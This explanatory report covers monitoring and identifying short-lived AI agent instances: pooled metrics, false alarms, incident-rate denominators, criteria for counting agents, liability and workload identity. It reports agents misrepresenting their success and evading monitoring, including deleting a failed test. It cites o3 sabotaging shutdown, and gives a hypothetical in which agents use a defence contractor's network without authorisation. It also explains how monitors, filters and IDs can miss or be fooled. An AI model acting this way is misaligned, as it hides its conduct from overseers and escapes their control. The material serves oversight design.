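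JCatascopia's AVG gives every machine equal weight. That is correct for the database rule, because the auto-scaler needs the load on a typical machine. Trihinas and colleagues also used AVG for response times in a test with 75 database machines, 25 on each of three clouds, but there it describes the average machine instead of the average request. Machines on Okeanos, a Greek public cloud, responded fastest at first, Amazon's did better as the numbers grew, and Flexiant's were the slowest throughout. The researchers also plotted each cloud separately, and an operator with only the overall average would have missed these differences.

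The weights matter more when machines are replaced often. If most machines are short-lived, as in the *LAVA* data, an average that counts each of the day's machines equally mostly reflects machines that did very little of the work.

Leitner and colleagues measure processing time with software that matches each item's start event with its end event and averages the differences over an hour, instead of using per-machine averages. An item that never finishes has no end event, so the average omits it. The average also omits any item so slow that 10,000 others start before it finishes, because the software compares only the latest 10,000 start events. An average over completed agent tasks would likewise omit every agent that got stuck or that somebody had to stop.

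Averaging percentiles from several machines generally doesn't give the percentile for the group, even if the average is weighted. A machine's 95th percentile response time is the time within which it answers 95 percent of its requests. Suppose two machines each receive 1,000 requests. The first answers all of them in 0.1 seconds. The second answers 920 in 0.1 seconds and 80 in 2 seconds, so its 95th percentile is 2 seconds. The average of the two percentiles is 1.05 seconds. But only 80 of the 2,000 requests, or 4 percent, were slow, so the 95th percentile for the pair is 0.1 seconds. According to the Prometheus documentation, averaging percentiles in this way gives "statistically nonsensical values".

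The usual solution is for each machine to send a histogram, which counts the requests in each range of response times. The server adds the counts for each range and estimates the percentile from the totals. *Histograms vs Summaries*, from the documentation for the widely used monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, explains that any number of histograms can be merged without loss as long as their ranges line up. The result is the same as if one machine had served all the requests.

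### The cost of naming every instance

An operator could keep every reading by storing it under the name of the instance that sent it. In Prometheus and similar systems, each combination of a metric and its labels is a separate time series with its own index entry. A tier of forty long-lived machines with 31 metrics each (the number Trihinas and colleagues used in one test) needs 1,240 series. If the forty are instead containers that last exactly a minute, the tier uses 57,600 instance names a day and creates almost 1.8 million series, although no more than 1,240 are active at once. If the readings were labelled only by tier, there would be 31 series.

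In that test, Trihinas and colleagues added machines one at a time until there were 150. With one monitoring server and a conventional database, the time to process and store a reading grew linearly with the number of machines. Readings that arrive faster than the server can store them wait in a queue, and the server may eventually drop some. Adding a second monitoring server and using a different type of database kept the time fairly stable. No machines left during the test, so it measured the effect of size but not of churn.

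Most agent projects could afford the labels. At 31 metrics per session, Carlini's compiler project, with nearly 2,000 sessions, would have needed about 62,000 series, and the Fermat run would have needed 31,000. Storing them would probably have cost far less than running the models. The expense is a bigger problem for a company with a million short sessions a day, which would create 31 million series. Such a company could label its metrics only by agent type and put the instance's name in an event log, where each extra name adds a few characters but no new series.

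### One agent in a thousand

Suppose that a monitor gives every agent instance a concern score between 0 and 1. Of 1,000 instances, 999 score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, perhaps because it is copying customer records to an outside server. The mean is:

(999 × 0.02 + 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.02093

The mean on a dashboard rises from 0.020 to 0.021, while the median and the 99th percentile stay the same. In practice, the ordinary scores would also vary. If their standard deviation is 0.02, the mean of 1,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.0006, so a change of 0.0009 is only about 1.5 standard errors. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that change would also go off by chance in about 7 percent of checks.

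Other ways of combining the scores do better in this case and worse in others:

| Scores of the 1,000 instances | Mean | Maximum | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Thirty at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 30 |
| All at 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.06 | 0 |

The maximum reading reveals a single bad instance but is the same whether there are one or thirty, so a count of instances above the threshold is needed to tell those cases apart. The mean clearly shows when every instance gets slightly worse, which the other two mostly miss. None of the three identifies the bad instance, so an overseer who wants to read its log or stop it needs an alert for each instance that crosses the threshold. Even those alerts can miss harm spread over several agents, because individually harmless quirks may add up to a bad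 overall outcome, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out.

When Trihinas and colleagues monitored their own monitoring servers, they tracked the maximum storage time reported by any server, because one overloaded server can lose readings even if the others are idle.

An average can hide a faulty web server just as easily, but the small change in the average roughly reflects the harm, because one faulty server in a thousand receives about a thousandth of the visitors. The damage an agent does isn't proportional to its share of the work. For example, one instance with the right permissions can delete a database that the other 999 depend on.

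Agents are also less alike than web servers. Even instances with the same configuration can have different tasks, as the 999 helpers in the Fermat run did. An overseer could sort agents by task and compare each with its closest peers, much as the researchers plotted the three clouds separately. That would help with readings such as running time or number of tool calls, but the good conduct of 998 helpers would still not be evidence that the last one had behaved.

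In that run, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions, so Martin and colleagues didn't rely on pooled readings for safety. Checking single actions matters because an instance's score can itself be an average. If an agent takes 200 actions and 199 of them score 0.02, one action at 0.95 raises the average only to 0.025, and a threshold of 0.5 on that average would miss it. An instance's score should therefore depend on its worst action.

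### False alarms

Checking every instance also creates the work of handling false alarms, which grow more frequent as instances are added. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless instances, forty instances will produce a false alarm about once in 25 rounds of checking. With 10,000 instances, each round will produce 10 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is over 99.99 percent, so an alarm based on the maximum score would go off in nearly every round.

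If one of the 10,000 instances is misbehaving, the expected number of alerts rises from 10 to at most 11, but the actual count varies by about three by chance, so counting alerts doesn't reliably detect it. A person or a second monitor has to check every alert to find the one that matters.

Churn adds to the workload because the number of false alarms depends on how many instances start, not how many are running. A group of forty instances, each replaced after a minute, would produce about 58 false alarms a day at the same error rate. Checking individual actions adds even more. If 10,000 instances take 100 actions each and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of actions, it will raise 1,000 false alarms. Getting back to 10 would require an error rate of 0.001 percent, and a monitor that rarely raises false alarms might miss more real cases. A cheaper option is to have a fast monitor select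 suspicious actions and a slower, more careful one examine only those.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the number of alerts can be manageable. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. These figures don't measure how many cases the monitor missed. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees may also have missed some cases.

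### What to divide by

Overseers often convert incident counts into rates to compare weeks or companies. With short-lived instances, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose that 400 tasks required 3,000 agent instances, each running for two minutes, and that 12 incidents occurred, all in different instances and different tasks. The rate is then 3% of tasks, 0.4% of instances, or 0.12 incidents per hour of agent running time.

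| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12 / 3,000 | 0.4% |
| Tasks | 12 / 400 | 3% |
| Instance-hours | 12 / 100 | 0.12 per hour |

All three rates are correct. A customer who hands over a task would probably want to know that 3 percent of tasks involve an incident. An engineer comparing these agents with others that run for hours might prefer the rate per instance-hour, since a longer run leaves more time for something to go wrong.

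The rate per instance is the easiest to change without any change in what the agents do. If the harness split each two-minute instance into four of thirty seconds, there would be 12,000 instances and the rate would fall to 0.1 percent, even though the incidents, tasks and hours stayed the same. Idle instances would similarly lower the rate per hour. The rate per task is harder to dilute, though an operator could still redefine one task as several. The rate per task also requires care when incidents cluster, because if all 12 had happened in one task, only 0.25 percent of tasks would have been affected.

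The same events can be measured as a share of traffic or as a share of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as expecting certain safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic soon changed how the safeguards worked, but under that estimate they would have affected 30 percent of the affected organisations' traffic if those organisations produced 0.1 percent of all traffic, or 3 percent if they were heavy users who produced 1 percent.

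*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severely evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. OpenAI's moderate alerts amount to fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories. This rate can't be compared directly with Zhang's because the two monitors looked for different things and used different thresholds, and a session may not be the same length as a trajectory.

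The denominator of a per-instance incident rate also depends on the list of running instances. If polling misses most of the short-lived instances but their incidents still reach a log, the rate will be too high.

### A filter for small changes

JCatascopia's collectors can discard a new reading instead of sending it to the server if it differs from the previous one by no more than a set margin, such as 1 percent. If processor use was 50 percent and is now 50.3, the collector sends nothing, and the server continues to use the earlier value.

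Trihinas and colleagues report that JCatascopia reduced network traffic by 41 percent compared with existing tools. The filter accounts for only part of that saving, because in their tests JCatascopia sent less than Ganglia and Lattice even with the filter off. Amazon was charging $0.12 per gigabyte at the time, so the saving was noticeable on a large deployment.

Skipping small changes in load loses little, because an auto-scaler that acts at 85 percent doesn't need to distinguish 50 from 50.3. However, the published formula does not make clear whether "previous" means the last reading the collector took or the last one it sent. If it means the last one sent, the server's figure is never off by more than the margin, but if it means the last one taken, a slow climb could go unreported. A value that rose by 0.9 percent with each reading would double after 78 readings, or six and a half minutes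 at one reading every five seconds, without the collector sending anything.

The filter is unsuitable for records of conduct, because a serious act can change a reading only slightly. If an agent that normally sends 10 megabytes between readings also uploaded a 50-kilobyte file of passwords, its traffic would rise by half a percent, and the filter would discard the reading. The filter also loses details of repeated acts. If an agent deletes one file every minute, its reading for deletions per minute stays at one, and the collector reports it only once. The server could work out the number of deletions by assuming that no report means no change, but not which files were deleted. An overseer may need to investigate each deletion, even when it looks exactly like the one before.

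Recording every action costs more than sending filtered metrics. Keeping only a sample of the records, as tracing tools often do for web requests, would lower the cost but could leave out the one action that matters. It is safer to filter only the data on processor use, memory and traffic, and to record every tool call and file edit.

### Where pooled figures still work

Pooling readings from agents is still useful for questions about cost and load, which concern the group as a whole. The spending of 1,000 agents is the sum of what each one spends, and an operator deciding whether to rent more machines for them needs the same tier-level figures that an auto-scaler uses. Trihinas and colleagues used such figures to test whether their video service should cap each tier at five machines. The cap reduced costs, but videos took so long to load that the projected loss of revenue exceeded the saving.

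Pooling is also the best way to detect a small change that affects every instance, since agents running the same model tend to share its weaknesses. Suppose a new version of a model raises the share of sessions in which the agent severely overstates its success from 2 percent to 3 percent. Nobody could detect the change from a single session. In two samples of 8,600 sessions, one for each version, the count would rise from about 172 to 258, a difference of more than four standard errors. Monitoring each instance separately would produce some extra alerts, but an overseer would have to add them up to see that the model had become worse.

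## What counts as one AI agent

The incident rates in the previous section counted agent instances, but a company that says it runs fifty agents may be counting something larger. People disagree about where one AI agent ends and the next begins, and the answer can affect who pays for damage and how many programs an engineer has to stop. Cloud engineers rarely have this problem with tiers, because the operator decides what counts as one tier and could turn a tier of forty web servers into two by relabelling half of them.

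### Seven possible criteria

Several facts about an agent instance could do the work of the operator's label. Each gives a rule for deciding whether two instances belong to the same agent:

- Same model: both instances run on identical weights, the numbers that a model learned in training.
- Same configuration: both started from the same saved settings, which include the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and usually the choice of model.
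- Same principal: both act for the same person or organisation.
- Same context window: both are the same running copy, working from one continuous text. Two separate instances then never count as one agent.
- Same continuing memory: one instance stopped, and the other took over the memory it had saved. A copy that someone makes while the original can still carry on counts as a new agent.
- Same root: following the lineage back from each instance leads to the same first instance, which no other agent started.
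- Same goals: both pursue the same stable and coherent set of aims, as far as their behaviour shows.

Hardware is a poor basis for counting AI agents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different parts of a country, while a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. They ask which part of a language model, if any, might count as a mind, but an overseer deciding what counts as one agent has to consider many of the same candidates.

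Every instance has a model, a configuration and a principal, so the criteria overlap. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity and warns that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. A model keeps its identity until someone retrains it. A configured agent lasts for a session or a task. A workload, meaning one running process or container, is short-lived. Delegated authority lasts as long as the permission a person or organisation granted. Workloads don't correspond one-to-one with context windows, because an agent and its subagents can share a sandbox.

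### Logical agents and what is running for them

*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes the logical agent from its "current runtime presence", meaning whatever is running for it at the moment. A logical agent may continue to exist while its work moves from a phone to a nearby server and then to a cloud. Several agents can share a device, and an agent can use more than one. An identity tied to a device or network address would change with every move.

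Giving every instance a long-lived identity would cause other problems. Li and colleagues expect it to add unnecessary complexity and create difficulties with privacy and management. In Carlini's compiler project, a register with a permanent entry for each session instead of each loop would have nearly 2,000 entries. Those sessions lasted less than three hours on average, even assuming the loops never paused.

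Li and colleagues leave it to future research to find a rule for assigning runtime presences to logical agents. Of the seven criteria, the context window identifies a runtime presence, and each of the other six could define a logical agent.

### The instance as the smallest unit

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for particular AI instances, much as a tail number identifies a particular aircraft. An identifier would let people look up information such as earlier incidents, though checking that information is a separate problem. In the paper's main text, an instance corresponds to "a context window and an (initial) user".

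One continuous chat session is therefore one instance. If the user asks the chatbot to regenerate a reply, a new instance begins. The two instances have the same text up to that point, but neither affects the other afterwards unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account.

Chan and colleagues chose this unit because they wanted an identifier to carry information relevant to how the instance will behave. If an attacker slips a malicious instruction into one session, people who deal with that session have reason to be careful, but another user's session with the same model is unaffected. An identifier for a whole system such as ChatGPT could carry only information that holds for every user.

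Chan and colleagues say in a footnote that the short definition ignores memory. In an appendix, they give a more general one, in which an instance corresponds to an initial user and an interaction history. The difference matters for long tasks, because an agent that fills its context window and continues from a summary works from new text but arguably keeps the same interaction history.

In the general definition, the initial user can be a person, a group or a piece of software. A helper's initial user might therefore be the lead agent that started it, in which case the definition alone would not identify a human. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each instance's identifier to those of the instances that came before and after it, which would let an investigator trace the sequence of instances.

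Chan and colleagues admit several limits. The company running the model can't detect every new instance, because a user can write software that combines the outputs of two instances into a third system. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new session, which leaves no link between the two. Instances on the same chip are supposed to be independent, but a programming error or a shortcut in the calculations could let one affect another. They also leave open how much information about related instances an identifier should include.

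### Counting one small deployment

Suppose an assistant with one model and one configuration serves two users. Each user has a lead agent, and each lead starts five helpers, which makes 12 instances. One user then regenerates a helper's reply, which creates a 13th instance. Later, one lead crashes, and the harness restarts it with an empty context window and its saved memory, which creates a 14th.

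| Criterion | Number of agents | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 1 | Every instance |
| Same configuration | 1 | Every instance |
| Same principal | 2 | One agent for each user |
| Same root | 2 | One for each lead, treating the restarted lead as the original |
| Same continuing memory | 13 | 2 leads, 10 helpers and the regenerated branch |
| Same context window | 14 | The same 13, plus the restarted lead |
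| Same goals | Unknown | Depends on what the instances are trying to achieve |

Some of these counts depend on further decisions. If both users work for the same company and the company is the principal, the count by principal falls to 1. The count by root is 2 only if the harness records the restart as a continuation. No agent started the new lead, so a lineage that recorded only starts would show 3 roots.

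The restarted lead is also a borderline case for Chan and colleagues. They tentatively suggest that an instance should keep its identifier when a user reloads its saved history, because its earlier incidents are still relevant. If the restarted lead kept its identifier, there would be 13 identifiers. But this lead has only the memory it saved, which may be much less than its full history, so it is unclear whether the restart counts as reloading.

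The totals include everything that has ever run. The old lead is no longer in use, and if the user also abandons the first version of the helper's reply, only 12 of the 14 context windows remain in use. An engineer deciding what to stop needs the count of 12, while an investigator needs all 14.

Each of these counts could also be the denominator of an incident rate. If one helper deletes a file by mistake, the incident involves 7 percent of agents if they are counted by context window, 50 percent if by user and 100 percent if by model.

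### Forks and merges

A fork occurs when someone copies an agent's saved state to a second server and starts it there. Both copies have the same name and memories, and would give the same answers to questions about their past. There is still one agent if we count by model, configuration or principal, which are all unchanged, but there are two if we count by context window.

Forking causes the most trouble for the criterion of continuing memory, because both copies continue the original's memory equally well. They can't both be the original, since they would then be the same agent, but one copy can delete a file while the other does nothing. The definition given earlier avoids the problem by counting whichever copy was there first as the original. It doesn't resolve the case where the original stops and two successors start together.

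*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) draws on John Locke's theory that personal identity consists in continuity of memory. It also compares agents that fork, merge or receive a new model to Derek Parfit's cases in which one person divides into two, two fuse into one, or someone's parts change gradually. It cites patients with severe amnesia who keep aspects of themselves through habits, emotions and the people around them, which suggests that human identity doesn't depend on memory alone.

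*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a persistent agent administratively, as an identity record, a memory and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and server are replaceable. A copy with the right contents counts as the continuation of the agent only if it also has the authority to continue.

In this design, an agent moves to a new server in stages. The software stops the old copy from taking on work, saves its state and checks it, then installs the state on the new server and checks it again. Only then may the new copy act, and the old one must stay inactive. A second copy run from the same saved state is a replica, while a copy set up with its own identity and private memory under separate control is a descendant and counts as a new agent.

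Much as with what belongs to a tier, someone with authority decides which copy is the original. The decision binds only copies that comply with it. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their software cannot control a detached copy that has its own working credentials.

Chan and colleagues treat the branches as separate instances and link both to their common ancestor, without choosing either as the original. That is enough for most investigations, which need to know which copy acted and where its instructions came from. A malicious instruction that arrived after the fork is in only one copy, but if it arrived before, both copies have it and an overseer should check both.

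Merged instances are hard to count by principal or by root. Chan and colleagues imagine software that takes two users' instances, has them debate a question and gives both users the result. They count the merged instance as new, because the users could keep running the original two. But it acts for two principals and descends from two roots. An overseer who counts by root must either count it twice or treat everything that both users have started as a single agent.

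Merging memories is even harder, because two copies of an assistant might record different times for the same meeting, and someone would have to decide which to keep. Zhao and Zhao leave how to merge diverged memories as an open problem.

### A change of model midway

While agents were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI switched them to a further trained version of their model. If agents are counted by model, one agent worked on the problem before the switch and another after it. That is an odd way to describe a large group that carried on with the same work. Counting agents by continuing memory fits this case better.

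Zhao and Zhao followed a real agent through such a change. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex and its model with Anthropic's Claude Code and a Claude model, and finally moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the identifiers of 22 earlier tasks survived, so if continuing memory is the criterion, it remained one agent throughout.

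The agent had no unfinished work during these moves. In a separate study, Zhao and Zhao moved agents from Codex to another AI service, Muse, partway through small arithmetic tasks, and then back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, with a person supervising. These results show that records can survive a change of model, but not that the agent behaves as it did before, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim that it does.

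*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that an agent may keep its individual history when its model changes, but the new model may use the same information differently. A year of good conduct under the old model therefore gives an overseer weaker evidence of how the agent will behave under the new one. Whenever the underlying model changes, Chan and colleagues would also change the part of the identifier that names the system, so that nobody overlooks the switch.

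The model handling a conversation can also change partway through, as when a service sends easy questions to a standard model and hard ones to a reasoning model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory. On that view, a single entity can persist through a change of model.

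Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one agent for each model. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal results for every earlier position in the text and draws on them later. They calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, uses 64,000 links to earlier positions after 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A different model that takes over receives the transcript but has to compute its own internal results. This may matter a great deal to the question of minds, but it matters less to an overseer, who can follow the transcript across the switch and normally has no access to either model's internal results.

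An agent's behaviour can also change while everything in the records stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which carefully chosen conversations, for instance about risky financial advice, pushed a model into a harmful persona without changing its weights. The model, user and context window were the same before and after. This might count as a new agent only by the criterion of goals, so an overseer who relied on the other criteria would need to detect the change from the agent's behaviour.

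### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, approaches the question through liability for harm. It distinguishes thin identity, which ties every act of an AI to a human principal, from thick identity, which divides AIs into lasting units, each with its own stable and coherent goals. The two correspond roughly to the criteria of principal and goals.

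In their main example, set in 2030, a user allows Claude 6.1-Agent to improve a slow home internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a network service that runs on GPT-7. Small Qwen agents test the router and look for nearby access points, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the group. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation.

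The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that an AI identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that AI as theirs. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An outside service that mapped the networks says it only relayed what users had sent it. To establish thin identity, an investigator would have to find out whose instructions the unknown Claude was following. Thick identity would also require working out whether the eighteen Claude instances, including the original, shared one set of goals, and whether any of the other AIs shared it.

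Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why thick identity is hard to establish:

- Swarms: when seventeen copies work on parts of one job, it is difficult to tell whether they have one set of beliefs and desires or seventeen.
- Coordination across models: Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa can work together closely, so sorting them by developer may split a group with a single aim.
- Gradual replacement: like the ship of Theseus, which loses its planks one at a time, an agent may receive new weights, a new system prompt and new context until nothing of the original is left.
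- Rapid creation and destruction: some instances exist for one small job and others for years, which makes a general rule hard to write.
- Copying: someone may copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation. Each copy may then inherit a different part of the original.
- Limits on observation: nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights. Behaviour can mislead, because two instances may act alike for different reasons or differently for the same reason.

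An operator could settle some of these cases by convention, for example by declaring that an agent keeps its identity when its system prompt changes but becomes a new agent when its model changes. A convention cannot determine what an instance is trying to achieve, so the limits on observation would remain.

Asking the agents does not reliably get around those limits, because their answers can be inconsistent even about simpler facts. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents written identities that included a name, a mission, values and a "parent" agent they descended from. When they asked directly for the parent across 48 combinations of identity and model, all 48 answers contained the right name. When they asked each agent to say in four sentences who it was and where it came from, only one answer named the parent, while 14 gave the agent's own name and 39 gave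 the name of the software it ran on.

### Whether it is enough to find the human

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, so the important question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when an AI causes harm. If he is right, thin identity is sufficient. It would then make no difference whether the internet case involved one Claude or eighteen, provided that an investigator could connect each act to the right person. This would help overseers, because they can record a principal before an agent starts and do not have to interpret the agent's goals.

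Arbel and colleagues reply that humans can't control everything their agents do. They ask readers to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee commits murder and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should pay if it encouraged the crime or carelessly failed to prevent it. But it often can't know what an employee intends or watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can simply not commit the murder.

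An AI agent makes many decisions that its user never sees, and a user who checked them all would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Relying on the principal is also difficult in practice, because the principal may be in another country, unable to pay, dead or impossible to find.

The law can influence agents directly only if it penalizes the right ones. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are satisfied as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to protect Betty, and the law has to treat the two as one. Similarly, a penalty on one of eighteen Claude instances might have no effect if the other seventeen could finish the job.

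The reply makes a good case that human liability leaves gaps, but is less convincing that penalties on agents would fill them. A human employee can expect to live through a prison sentence, while a helper that runs for 40 seconds and saves no memory has little to lose. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents pursue goals and adjust to disincentives, and in their simulation, language models respond to changing legal incentives. They also propose placing agents inside "algorithmic corporations" with assets that a court could seize. This could deter a group whose goals outlast its individual instances, but a helper that pursues only its present task might ignore a later loss to the corporation.

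Even without penalties, how an agent's goals extend across its copies can affect safety. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy.

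Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce this kind of resistance. Arbel and colleagues point out that this would reassure an agent only if its goals would survive along with the weights. An agent that cared about finishing one user's task would still lose the chance when the session ended.

### A different unit for each question

Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct way of counting. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) propose four levels in *Counting (on) large language models*, and Beckmann and Butlin cite them as arguing that the right level depends on the context. An overseer has practical reasons to use more than one unit, because different questions require looking at different groups of instances.

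| Question | Most useful unit |
|---|---|
| Has a new version of the model become less honest? | Model |
| Did a badly written system prompt cause the fault? | Configuration |
| Who is responsible for the work? | Principal |
| Which copy deleted the file, and what had it read beforehand? | Context window |
| Has this assistant made the same mistake in earlier sessions? | Continuing memory |
| What did the whole task cost, including the helpers? | Root |
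| Would the other instances do the same thing if they had the chance? | Goals |

An overseer can count agents by several units from one set of records, provided that the records start from the smallest unit. For the assistant with two users, the overseer could keep a table with 14 rows, one for each context window. The columns would give the model, the configuration, the user, the instance that started it, and any stopped instance whose memory it took over. The first three columns would show 1 model, 1 configuration and 2 users. Counting the restarted lead and its predecessor as one agent gives 13 agents by continuing memory, and tracing which agent started which gives 2 roots.

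But a table with one row for each user could not show which helper deleted the file. Chan and colleagues say that once identifiers link to those of earlier instances, other definitions would serve the same purposes as well as their own.

Kubernetes labels already allow this kind of grouping. An agent instance could have separate labels for its model, principal and root, but any label for its goals would be a guess.

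Rules, however, have to define in advance what counts as one agent. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. Arbel and colleagues object that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

How a company counts agents affects how well a spending limit works. If each agent can spend $100, the assistant in the example can spend $1,400 when each context window counts as an agent, $1,300 when each continuing memory does, $200 when each user does, or $100 when each model does. If the limit applied to each context window, a lead could get another $100 whenever it started a helper, and a restart would also give it a new allowance. A limit for each principal would prevent both, as long as every new instance inherits its principal from whatever started it and cannot name a different one.

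## Giving a short-lived agent an identity that can be checked

An agent can name a principal it doesn't act for, and an ordinary log will record the claim without checking it. Suppose a harness adds the line "agent: invoice-helper, user: Maria" to every request it sends to a company's file service, and the service copies the line into its log. Any program that can reach the service can send the same line, and the log entries will look identical. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker could mimic any name an AI system sends with its requests.

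The problem is worse when software grants permissions based on such a line. Oswal and Cadeddu note that if an agent framework puts the caller's identity in a header and the policy software reads it from there, the agent is choosing its own principal. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft internet standard for naming programs, forbids recipients to treat a plain-text identifier as authenticated. An identifier is authenticated only if it comes from a credential that the recipient has verified cryptographically.

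### Three ways to fake an ID

Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the company that runs an agent might create its ID, and an airline that receives a booking from the agent might want to check it. An attacker could interfere in three ways:

- Tampering: the attacker changes the ID on its way to the airline, perhaps by removing an earlier incident. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, prevents this because the airline's software would detect the change.
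- ID spoofing: the attacker writes a new ID and claims that the company created it. The company can prevent this by signing its IDs with a private key. The airline checks the signature with the matching public key, after a trusted third party has confirmed whose key it is.
- Instance spoofing: the attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The company's signature is still valid because the ID hasn't changed. The defence is to tie the ID to each message or file the agent produces. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard that attaches signed records of origin to images and other content.

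Instance spoofing is easy with bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer kind, the proof-of-possession token. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the signature covers the request's address, the time and a number used only once. A thief who has the token but not the key can't sign new requests. However, an attacker who takes over the agent's sandbox may be able to use the key from inside it.

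An ID can pass all three checks and still contain false information. By April 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, its public safety document. A signed ID that linked to the card would have been genuine but out of date. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a similar weakness. Companies write the "agent cards" that describe their agents and can sign them, but no third party confirms the contents.

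If investigators trust IDs that attackers can fake, they may blame an innocent user for someone else's agent, and that user may not know enough to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as the only evidence.

### How a program gets its first credential

A program needs a credential to prove what it is, but it should have to prove what it is before anyone gives it one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox. An operator could store a password in the image from which every machine starts, but then every copy would contain the same password, and anyone who could read the image could steal it.

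SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, avoids the stored password by having the platform vouch for the program. Each program gets a name made up of a trust domain, such as the company's internet domain, and a path, such as "billing/payments". SPIRE is software that checks programs and issues credentials under this standard. It has a central server and a daemon, or background program, on every machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the daemon an "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process on Amazon's cloud:

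1. An operator registers the program with the server. The entry pairs a name with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it, such as running under a particular Unix user or Kubernetes service account.
2. When a machine starts, its daemon gets an identity document from AWS and sends it to the server over an encrypted connection.
3. The server checks the document with AWS. It can also look up other facts, such as which auto-scaling group the machine belongs to. If everything is in order, it gives the daemon a credential of its own.
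4. The daemon uses this credential to fetch the registration entries for its machine. It requests a credential for each entry, and the server signs them.
5. A program on the machine asks the daemon for its identity, without giving a name or password. The daemon gets the program's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up details such as the user or service account.
6. The daemon compares these details with the registered conditions and hands over the matching credential.

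The credential is either a certificate with a private key, or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it. Credentials expire after one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and programs can fetch new ones before then. With that default, a credential can outlast a short-lived helper by almost an hour.

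The process suits auto-scaling because an operator can write conditions that fit every machine in a scaling group instead of registering the machines one by one. The resulting identity is also harder to fake than a Kubernetes label, because the evidence comes from the cloud provider and the operating system. But someone still has to control who can write registration entries and who can start programs under each account. An AI agent with permission to start containers under the payments account can obtain the payments identity without breaking any of SPIRE's rules.

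SPIFFE also depends on programs being isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credential, and the operator must provide that isolation. Subagents in Anthropic's hosted service aren't isolated from each other in this way, because they share a sandbox and its stored credentials.

### One name for many copies

SPIFFE's documentation defines a workload as one piece of software with one purpose, which may have many running instances that all "perform the same task". One of its examples is a web server that scales across many machines. All the machines can use the same name, so the database needs only one rule to admit the web tier, and that rule still works after the auto-scaler has replaced every machine.

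Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity distinguishes between the thousands of instances that one agent configuration may have, but this works only if the operator gives the instances separate names. Rosomakho and Salowey's draft leaves that choice to whoever issues the names. Instances may share a name if the issuer intends them to count as the same workload for access decisions and audits. An overseer who wants to know which instance deleted a file needs the issuer to treat them as different workloads.

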